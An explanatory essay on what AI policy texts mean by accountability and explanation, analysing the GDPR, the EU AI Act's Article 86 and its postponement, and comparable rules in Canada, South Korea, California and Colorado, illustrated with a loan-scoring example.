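# Accountability in AI policy documents and the missing technical detail on explanations

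## What do accountability, transparency and explanation mean in AI policy?

In AI policy, accountability means that the people and organisations behind an automated system have to answer for what it does. Laws and guidelines usually tie this to explanation, because it is hard to challenge a decision without some idea of how it was made. For example, a bank might refuse someone a loan because a scoring system it bought from a software company rated them a high default risk. It is unclear who owes the applicant an answer, since the bank made the decision, the software company built the model, and a credit agency may have supplied the data. It is also unclear what the answer should cover. The applicant may want to know which facts counted against them, how the model works in general, or why the bank thinks such a score is a good enough reason to refuse anyone.

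The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has set terms for these parties. The software company is the provider, which develops or commissions a system and places it on the market. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system, and the applicant is the affected person. Credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, which carry its strictest duties.

### Who answers to whom

Much of the writing on AI accountability starts from a definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, asked whether the institutions of the European Union answer to anyone. Bovens complained that "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and wanted a meaning narrow enough to tell whether an organisation is accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court,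 an auditor, a parliament or a single person. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

All of these parts have to be present. A bank that decides for itself what to tell its customers, and when, is doing public relations rather than being held to account. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from merely giving out information. The consequences need not be fines or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish anyone, but can expose a failure and leave others to act on it.

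That last point matters for the loan applicant, who can question the bank but has little power to penalize it for a bad answer. Whether the applicant is a forum in Bovens's sense therefore depends on whether someone can enforce their demands, such as a regulator that takes complaints or a court that hears claims. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds a third party, the public, to the model. Developers and operators are the actors, regulators are the forum, and the public makes demands of both, often through the courts.

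*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) applies the definition to AI and breaks it into seven questions: what for, about what, who, to whom, according to what, how, and what follows. In the paper's example, a bank that uses an AI system to grant loans may be accountable to a customer for its creditworthiness algorithm, on the ground that the data were discriminatory. The customer calls the bank to account by requesting an explanation, and may get the decision revised. A different answer to any of the seven questions changes the relationship. If the forum is a financial supervisor instead of the customer, the supervisor will probably be interested in error rates across thousands of loans and hardly at all in this one refusal.

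It is often hard to establish who should be held accountable. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who was responsible. One common remedy is to hold the whole organisation accountable and leave it to assign blame internally. Novelli and colleagues argue that opaque AI systems create much the same problem, since a discriminatory result may come from biased training data, a programming error, misuse, or some mixture of these. They also find that the European texts use the word "accountability" loosely. The ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group, a panel that advised the European Commission, treat it as both a general principle and a set of practices such as audit and redress, while the AI Act does not define it.

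### Transparency without accountability, and the reverse

Transparency is the availability of information about a system or its use. Suppose the bank publishes everything about its scoring model, including the inputs, the weights, the cut-off for refusal and the code. The system is now about as transparent as a system can be. But nobody is accountable if no one has the standing to question the bank about the model and nothing happens to the bank when the model turns out to be unfair. Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it.

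An organisation can also be held accountable without anyone explaining how its AI system works. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point to strict liability and statistical evidence. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for an injury its product caused, whatever its reasons for the design. With statistical evidence, if a lender's system approves more men than women once other factors are held equal, a court or regulator can act on the pattern without examining the inside of the model. In Bovens's terms, the lender would still have to explain its conduct, such as why it bought the system and how it tested it, but not the model's calculations. Pure strict liability doesn't require even an explanation of conduct, so it only partly meets Bovens's definition.

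Evidence about a system's overall performance does little to help an individual applicant because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, it cannot show whether a particular decision was wrong. This is the main reason to want explanations as well.

### Four words that policy texts mix up

Interpretability, explainability and auditability are closely related to transparency. Interpretability usually refers to whether a person can directly follow the model's own calculation. Explainability is broader and covers any means of giving someone an understandable account of what a system did, including a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is built. A system is auditable if someone who did not build it can establish what it did from records, from stored data or by running tests on it.

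A system can have some of these properties without having others. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe how an investigator could test a loan system for racial bias by resubmitting old applications with only the applicant's race changed. The investigator needs the stored applications and access to the system, but does not need to understand how it works internally. A system that nobody can interpret may therefore still be auditable. If a bank instead uses a simple formula that fits on one sheet of paper but deletes its applications every week, the formula is interpretable, but nobody can audit the bank's past refusals.

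People disagree about whether interpretability and explainability mean the same thing. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a widely used survey of social science research on explanation, equates them. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners and researchers considered the two terms interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that usage in the research literature is still inconsistent.

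Policy documents use these terms just as loosely. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the AI Act. The documents used "explainability" and "traceability" in place of "transparency" so often that the researchers had to count a definition of any of the three as a definition of transparency. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed EU, US and UK texts in *Explainability in AI Policies* and found that most do not clearly define explainability or specify whom an explanation is for. For example, "end-user" might mean the loan officer who reads an applicant's score or the applicant.

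The meaning of "interpretable" affects what organisations must do. A bank required to use an "interpretable" system would have to choose a simple model under one reading, but could keep a complex one and attach a chart under another.

### What an explanation can be about

An explanation requirement is a legal or policy duty to tell someone how or why an automated system contributed to a result. The required explanation could cover the model in general, a single output, or the decision someone made based on that output.

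A global explanation describes how a model treats all cases, while a local explanation covers a single case. The two can differ sharply. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a credit model in which income carries half the weight overall, but one applicant was refused because of their credit history. Telling that applicant about income would describe the model accurately but mislead them about their refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think the law usually calls for local explanations. They say an explanation should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced the result. The applicant should be able to learn from it what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or why a similar applicant got a different answer.

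A justification differs from an explanation. Miller describes it as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. "Your postcode raised your risk score" may be an accurate explanation, but it doesn't show that a bank ought to judge people by postcode. Conversely, decision-makers sometimes offer a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, recounts how the US Supreme Court confines the review of government agencies to the grounds they invoked when they acted, and treats reasons supplied later with suspicion.

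Writers disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as part of justification, so a bank could not properly justify a refusal without also explaining it. Górski separates the two more sharply. He argues that nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired, and that a consumer likewise needs an argument connecting the relevant facts and rules, not the model's weights. Only the bank can justify the refusal, because the bank made that decision and the model only produced a score.

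### How the main explanation methods work

Suppose a bank uses a model with two inputs (the numbers are invented). The model starts at −1, adds 0.9 for each missed payment in the past year, and subtracts 0.03 for every thousand euros of annual income. An applicant with three missed payments and an income of €30,000 gets −1 + 2.7 − 0.9 = 0.8. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), turns this total into a 69% probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 50%. This is logistic regression, a common example of an interpretable model. Reading it takes some training, but the whole calculation is visible, so nobody needs a second method to describe it.

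Large neural networks pass their inputs through many layers of such steps, and nobody can follow them in this way. One response is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. The best-known method, SHAP, compares the applicant with an average case. If the average applicant has half a missed payment and earns €40,000, the average total is −1.75, and the refused applicant's total is 2.55 higher. SHAP assigns 2.25 of that gap to the missed payments and 0.3 to income. With a model this small, the split is simple subtraction. For a complex model, SHAP estimates how much the output changes when each input's real value is revealed, averaged over the different orders in which the inputs could be revealed. LIME, the other widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a simple model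 to those results. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the result to change. With two missed payments instead of three, the same applicant would have had a default probability of 47.5% and got the loan. An income of about €57,000 would also have been enough, so one refusal can have several correct counterfactuals. Some methods search only for changes a person could make. As Górski remarks, an applicant can cancel a credit card but cannot become younger.

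Researchers judge such explanations partly by faithfulness (how accurately they reflect what the model computed) and stability (whether similar cases receive similar explanations). They have to test by experiment how well current methods meet each criterion.

### Which texts bind

The texts that call for explanations differ greatly in legal force. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest, using EU law as the model.

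| Kind of text | Who writes it | If an organisation ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles of a law | The EU legislature | It breaks the law, and may face fines, orders or claims in court |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | It commits no breach by that alone, but has to show compliance some other way |
| Recitals, the numbered preamble to a law | The EU legislature | It commits no breach, though a court may use the recital to interpret an article |
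| Guidance | Regulators and other public authorities | It commits no breach by that alone, but a regulator may well ask why |
| Principles | Expert groups and international organisations | Nothing follows in law |

The binding articles appear in either regulations or directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly across the EU, while a directive, such as the one on consumer credit, sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws.

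Harmonised standards are unusual because they are voluntary but still have a legal effect. Nannini and colleagues explain that once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, an organisation that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. An international standard does not have this effect on its own. For example, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) lists the kinds of information that different parties may need about a system, and organisations can choose whether to adopt it.

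Much of the argument in Europe about a right to an explanation comes from the difference between an article and a recital. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71. Górski points out that the articles give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and scholars still disagree about whether that amounts to a right to an explanation.

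## What do EU texts require, and in what words?

The GDPR of 2016 mentions the right to an explanation only in a recital, which is not binding. An expert group used the word "explanation" freely in its 2019 guidelines, and the AI Act of 2024 includes a binding article on it, Article 86. None of these texts defines the word.

### The 2019 guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group based its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on four principles, one of which it called "explicability". Under this principle, organisations should be open about the purpose and capabilities of their systems, and decisions should be explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect. The group reasoned that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information. It conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such "black box" systems, it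 suggested substitutes such as traceability, auditability and clear communication about the system's capabilities.

The group then turned its principles into a more practical set of seven requirements. Under transparency, people whose lives a system significantly affects should be able to demand "a suitable explanation" that is timely and suited to their expertise. What counts as suitable depends on the context and on how much harm a wrong output could do. The group put auditability under a separate requirement, accountability, and took it to mean that others can assess a system's algorithms, data and design, though the company need not publish its intellectual property. Independent auditors should be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights.

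The guidelines are not binding, but they acknowledge that a full explanation may be unavailable and that something else would then have to replace it. This acknowledgement is hard to find in the laws.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the loan example this is the bank. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance" with them. The article calls this "accountability". This fits Bovens's definition fairly well, since a data protection authority can question the bank and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the bank has to account for how it handles data, for example whether the data are accurate and whether it collected more than it needed,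 and Article 5(2) does not oblige it to explain a refusal to anyone.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 come closer. In the same words, all three require the controller to disclose the existence of automated decision-making and, "at least in those cases", to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person.

The three articles apply at different times. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the applicant, and Article 14 when it gets data from someone else, such as a credit agency. Usually no decision has been made by then, so the bank can only describe how its scoring works in general. Article 15 applies when the applicant asks. This may be after a refusal, when there is a particular result to explain. Scholars argued for years over whether identical words could require a general description in one article and an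 account of an individual result in another. The Court of Justice decided in 2025 that Article 15 covers the individual decision.

The formula refers to the decisions described in Article 22(1). AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) divides this description into three conditions: the decision is based solely on automated processing, the processing involves personal data, and the result has legal or similarly significant effects. A bank whose loan officers genuinely reconsider every score would normally fall outside it, though the Court has narrowed this exclusion by treating a score as a decision in itself when it largely determines the outcome. The words "at least" suggest that controllers might owe the information in other cases too, but the articles don't specify any.

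Article 22 permits solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71 repeats these safeguards and adds the right to an explanation.

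The legislature wrote two nearly identical lists of safeguards and included an explanation only in the non-binding one. This weakens the argument that Article 22 itself contains a right to an explanation. The best reply is that people can't effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. For example, an applicant who doesn't know that missed payments counted against her can't point out that she never missed one.

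### What the AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, the provider documents the system for the authorities and writes instructions for the deployer, who deals with the affected person. The deployer receives less information than the authorities, and the affected person receives less still.

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation, and Annex IV lists what goes into it. The list includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider must also assess which technical measures would help deployers interpret the outputs. This is the most technical passage on the subject in either law. However, the documentation goes to authorities and certification bodies, and the refused applicant has no right under the Act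 to see it.

Article 13 of the AI Act (unrelated to Article 13 of the GDPR) requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". Because of the words "where applicable", a provider could argue that its system has no such capabilities and that there is therefore nothing to describe. The bank might then owe its customer an explanation that the software company never equipped it to give. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a legal study for Austria's social affairs ministry, that a deployer can't adequately explain a decision if it can't interpret the system's outputs.

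Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and to disregard or override it. The word "correctly" is the closest the Act comes to requiring faithfulness, but it describes what the overseer should be able to do, and the article sets no test for whether an interpretation is correct.

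Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system". Recital 93 adds that deployers should tell them about their right to an explanation. Hospes and colleagues recommend interpreting Article 26(11) to include this second duty, since people rarely use rights they don't know about.

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | When | About what | Main exceptions |
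| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Art. 5(2) | Controller | In practice, the data protection authority | At all times | Compliance with the data protection principles | None in the article |
| GDPR, Arts. 13 and 14 | Controller | The person whose data it processes | On collecting the data, or within a month if they come from elsewhere | Existence, logic and consequences of automated decisions | The person already has the information; under Art. 14, also disproportionate effort and professional secrecy |
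| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | Controller | The person whose data it processes | Within a month of a request, or three months for complex ones | The same as Arts. 13 and 14 | Unfounded or excessive requests; other people's rights, including trade secrets, may limit the detail |
| GDPR, Art. 22(3) | Controller | The person subject to a solely automated decision | No time stated | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | Decisions that a law authorises, which need safeguards in that law |
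| AI Act, Art. 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and certification bodies | Before the system goes on the market, with updates | Logic, design choices, parameters, testing | Simplified form for smaller companies |
| AI Act, Art. 13 | Provider | Deployer | With the system | How to interpret and use the output | Several items only "where applicable" |
| AI Act, Art. 14 | Provider, through design; deployer, through staffing | The people overseeing the system | During use | Limits of the system, interpretation, override | Measures vary with risk and context |
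| AI Act, Art. 26(11) | Deployer | People about whom it makes decisions with the system | No time stated | The fact that it uses a high-risk system | Separate rules for law enforcement |
| AI Act, Art. 86 | Deployer | Affected person | After the decision; no deadline | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in EU or national law; cases where other EU law gives the right |

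### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the Commission's help site, reproduces the right to an explanation, which is one sentence of about a hundred words. Most of the sentence defines who can use the right.

The right to an explanation belongs to "any affected person", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes companies. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, thinks it does, and Hospes and colleagues advise deployers to assume so. They point out that other articles of the Act expressly mention natural persons while this one doesn't, and that it would be odd to protect a sole trader but not a one-person company. The question matters little in practice for lending, because the Act's entry on credit scoring covers only the scoring of natural persons.

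The decision must be "taken by the deployer". This wording works well when a bank runs its own scoring system, but badly when a credit agency runs the system and sells the scores. In an example from Hospes and colleagues, the agency is the deployer, but a phone company buys a customer's score and decides whether to offer a contract. They conclude that the customer can probably claim against the agency, on the theory that producing the score was itself a kind of decision. The customer may first have to make a GDPR access request to the phone company to learn which agency produced the score.

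Article 86 also requires that the deployer decided "on the basis of the output". Recital 171 is stricter, requiring the decision to rest "mainly" on the output, and some commentators would exclude systems that only help to prepare a decision. Hospes and colleagues reject this narrower reading because a recital cannot override an article. In their view, the output need only have had a real influence on the result, even if a human made the whole decision. On this point, Article 86 clearly reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR.

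Article 86 applies only if the output comes from a high-risk system "listed in Annex III", which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement. The article excludes point 2, critical infrastructure, which concerns safety components in areas such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. A household that loses power because such a component shut down part of the grid therefore cannot use Article 86 to ask why. The article also does not cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, unless Annex III separately lists the use.

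A listed system can also be exempt from high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. AlgoSoc worries that companies will use these exceptions to avoid the Act, since they make the initial judgment themselves. The exceptions don't apply to credit scoring, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

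The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, a test copied from Article 22 of the GDPR. The people it affects must also regard it as harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Nizioł takes the provision's words "they consider" to mean that the affected person decides whether this condition is met, and expects the right to reach almost every decision made with a high-risk system. Hospes and colleagues agree that the person's perspective matters, but report a dispute over purely financial harm. A bank might argue that a refused loan costs the applicant money without affecting any fundamental right. That result would be surprising, because the law lists credit scoring as high-risk partly for its possible effects on people's rights.

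Someone who meets all these conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. The first is "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". Hospes and colleagues consider this fairly easy to supply. The deployer describes the stage at which it used the system, how much of the decision the system determined, how far staff were free to depart from its output, and whether they did.

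The other is "the main elements of the decision taken", which is much less clear. In the earlier example, the applicant's score was 69% and the bank refused anyone above 50%. The bank could reply that it relied on the model's score and that the score was too high. On a literal reading, this may well cover both the model's role and the main elements of the decision, but the applicant still wouldn't know that missed payments accounted for most of the score.

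Hospes and colleagues think such an answer gives too little information. They count the main factors, the data behind them and their weights among the main elements, because recital 171 calls for an explanation that helps people exercise their rights, and because weights can reveal discrimination. They cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker for a narrower view, that the article generally doesn't cover the influence of particular input features unless that influence is a main element. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, goes further than either, arguing that the explanation should let people spot breaches of the Act itself, such as missing human oversight or biased data. It asks for official guidelines to that effect.

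The broader readings suit the purpose of the right better, but the wording doesn't require them. Even under the broadest reading, Article 86 doesn't require the stated factors to match what the model computed, or specify how anyone could check. It also sets no deadline, form or price. Hospes and colleagues suggest applying the GDPR's rules, so that the deployer would answer free of charge, in plain language and within a month.

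Paragraph 2 of Article 86 allows exceptions under EU or national law. Under paragraph 3, the right to an explanation applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. BEUC and AlgoSoc take this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where a person has a right to an explanation under the GDPR. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which lets borrowers request an explanation of an automated credit assessment, may also displace Article 86.

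For the loan applicant, Article 86 therefore matters mostly when a human really made the decision with the model's help. AlgoSoc's example is a public body whose algorithm selects people for fraud investigators to examine. Article 86 would also matter if the system used no personal data. One could argue that the words "only to the extent" also preserve a right to an account of the system's role, since the GDPR nowhere expressly requires one, but no court has decided this.

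A deployer that ignores a request for an explanation under Article 86 may face only a small penalty. Anyone can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. But Article 99(4), which sets EU-wide maximum fines for specific breaches, does not list Article 86. Member states therefore have to set the penalty themselves, whereas a breach of Article 15 of the GDPR can bring that law's highest fines everywhere in the EU.

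### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections contain Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, and the duties in Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which still has the general date.

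On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. Steptoe, a law firm, observes that the new regulation leaves the dates of all other obligations unchanged, though the firm does not discuss Article 86 specifically. Comparing the old wording with the new supports this reading. In the original *EU AI Act*, Article 113 deferred one part of Article 6 together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", wherever they appeared, while the new clause names only three sections. A claimant could add that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that a court can already consult that list.

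The opposing view is that the right exists in law but nobody can use it yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply yet. The Commission took this position in December 2025, when it presented its proposal to a group of national officials. Its slides, *Omnibus VII* (2025), state that duties such as Article 86 "may already apply" but "do not yet have practical effect", because no one is subject to them. The slides predate the final text, but the final text defers the same three sections.

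Later official documents support the same reading. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the rule for Annex III systems "and the corresponding obligations" as postponed to December 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same date for the duty to report serious incidents, which is also in Chapter IX. Neither source binds a court, and the guidelines expressly leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

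The Commission's conclusion looks right, and Article 111(2) also supports it. As amended, that paragraph exempts operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before Chapter III applied, unless the design changes significantly after that date. For Annex III systems, the date is most naturally read as 2 December 2027, and every such system in use today reached the market before then. So even if a court accepted that Article 86 is in force, the deployer could probably argue that the Act does not yet apply to it.

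This exemption will outlast the postponement. According to recital 39 of the new regulation, if one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A software company could sell an unchanged scoring model to banks well after 2027 without the high-risk duties, and applicants at those banks might never gain a right under Article 86. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Credit models need regular retraining, so how long they stay exempt will depend largely on how much retraining counts as a significant change of design.

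None of this affects the GDPR. A refused applicant who wants reasons in December 2026 should rely on its Article 15, provided the decision was automated enough to fall under it.

### Proposals to change the GDPR, and one that failed

Article 15 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its AI Act amendments passed quickly, while a separate proposal would amend the GDPR. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, one change would let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting their data. This could make explanations harder to get, since people often want them for other purposes, such as suing a bank.

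The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are allowed and to permit more of those connected to a contract. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in areas like credit and employment, and human review a formality. Neither change would have clarified what an explanation must contain.

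By the spring of 2026, the Article 22 proposal had disappeared from a draft of the member states' first compromise text, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary from the opposite camp, complained that the Council was cutting the proposed articles and lengthening the recitals. If that continues, the GDPR may gain more passages like recital 71. Negotiations are still open, and the consultancy usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027. Until then, Articles 15 and 22 stay as they are.

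The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. If the company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, has similar rules on disclosure and presumptions. However, it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover a refused loan.

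## Do texts outside the EU say more?

A few texts outside the EU say more. Canada lists what an explanation of a government decision has to contain, Colorado has drafted rules under which a company breaks the law if it can't explain a refusal, and US lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing applicants since the 1970s. Most texts are no more precise than Article 86, and many don't call for explanations at all.

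The best available count is in Sloane and Wüllhorst's *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (2025). They searched policy databases and the web in 2022 and 2023 for AI laws and bills in Europe, the United States and Canada. After removing duplicates, they had 129 texts, which they read and coded by hand for the kinds of transparency each required. They found 157 transparency mandates, but 48 of the texts had none. Assessments of a system's risks made up 35% of the mandates, disclosures 27%, audits 16%, inventories of the systems an organisation uses 13%, human involvement 8%, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, 1%.

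None of these categories is about explaining a decision to the person it affects. Disclosure comes closest, but it usually means telling people that an AI system is in use. The audit mandates are often vague. Even a more specific one, such as New York City's annual bias audit of hiring tools, tests for discrimination between groups and doesn't explain why an employer rejected a particular applicant.

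The method explains some of this. Sloane and Wüllhorst left out general privacy laws such as the GDPR, which contain many explanation duties. Their sample is also 90% American, and 55% of the texts were inactive or not yet enacted. The percentages therefore show what mostly American lawmakers had considered requiring by October 2023, and are little guide to what companies have to do.

### Principles, a treaty and a risk framework

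The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are not binding. Under them, organisations that build or run AI systems should give people plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, so that those affected can understand it. The 2024 revision qualified this with "where feasible and useful". It didn't specify who decides what is useful, or to whom, and a bank and a refused applicant could easily disagree.

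The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty binding on the states that ratify it. Its article on transparency requires only "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk. The article on remedies is more useful. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, the information given to affected people must be enough for them to contest the decision. That information can at least be tested by asking whether a person could have used it to build a challenge. However, states need only pass it on to affected people where "appropriate and applicable", and they have considerable freedom in how they apply the treaty to private companies.

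The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations. It lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. In its terms, explainability concerns how a system produced an output, and interpretability concerns what the output means to someone using the system for its intended purpose. (In the more common usage, interpretability concerns the model's own calculation.)

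NIST had published two much more detailed reports on the subject in 2021. The framework takes its two definitions from one of them, David Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8367). Broniatowski drew on research showing that people tend to base decisions more on the gist of information than on its details. A loan officer could therefore read a complete account of how a model works and still not know what a score of 69% means for an application.

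The other report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312), by Phillips and colleagues, is closer to a specification. Under its principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. This field calls the third principle faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision, because a model can make the correct decision about an applicant even when the explanation misdescribes how the model reached it.

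Very little of this made it into the framework, which mentions the two reports in a parenthesis. Its main action item on explanation is for organisations to explain, validate and document the model and to interpret its output in context. NIST's main guidance therefore leaves out the requirement to check the explanation against the model, which NIST had already written down and which Article 86 also lacks.

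### Canada, South Korea and California

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. A department first fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a score. According to Sloane and Wüllhorst, the score depends on factors such as the system's design, its data, and the nature and impact of its decisions. The score places the system on one of four levels, and the duties increase with the level.

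In the directive's original form, a department with a level I system only had to explain common results in general terms, for instance on a web page. At level II it had to explain a refusal on request, and at levels III and IV it had to send the explanation with the refusal. The level therefore determined when people got an explanation and how individual it was, but little about what it should contain.

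A 2023 revision of Canada's directive specified that an explanation should cover the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria applied to the data, the output and how to interpret it, and a justification of the decision that includes the principal factors. This list is better than anything in the EU texts. It includes both an explanation of the output and a justification of the decision, which most laws treat as one. However, the directive only covers the federal government's own decisions, so it does not apply when a Canadian bank refuses someone a loan.

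South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to private companies. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring and loan screening. Companies must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data, as far as technically feasible. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

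The Act's limit of technical feasibility gives companies an awkward incentive to use models that are hard to explain. A company with a simple model has to explain it fully, but a company whose model nobody understands can argue that little explanation is feasible, and the Act doesn't require it to choose a different model.

California's rules on automated decisions, made under the state's consumer privacy law, are more concrete. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison of the California and Colorado regimes, gives their start date as 1 January 2027. Before using a system, a business must tell people which categories of personal information affect the output and how it will use that output. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output, and what the business did with that output. A prospective tenant could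 learn their score, which Article 86 does not clearly guarantee.

Many decisions will fall outside these rules. They apply only when a system "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and a business avoids this if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A company can therefore employ such a reviewer instead of explaining its system to customers. This is a reasonable alternative if the reviewer really does the work, but customers still don't get an explanation. Smaller businesses are also mostly exempt. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the privacy law covers a business only if it has roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing data.

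### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into practice. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

Colorado's 2024 law would have made companies state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention reasons. It gives companies 30 days after an adverse outcome to send a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. They must also explain the person's rights and how to request further details, such as the system's name, its developer and the sources of the data. A landlord could apparently comply by writing that it had turned down an application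 and that an automated score had contributed.

The attorney general's office then proposed restoring the requirement to give reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, would require companies to state the principal reasons "with specificity". Citing an applicant's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough, but citing "internal standards or policies" would not. A company that relied on an inference about someone would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. The draft's example is a job applicant rejected because of a socioeconomic status that the employer inferred from employment history and location. A company that relied on a score would also have to disclose it, such as a predicted property damage risk of 82 out of 100.

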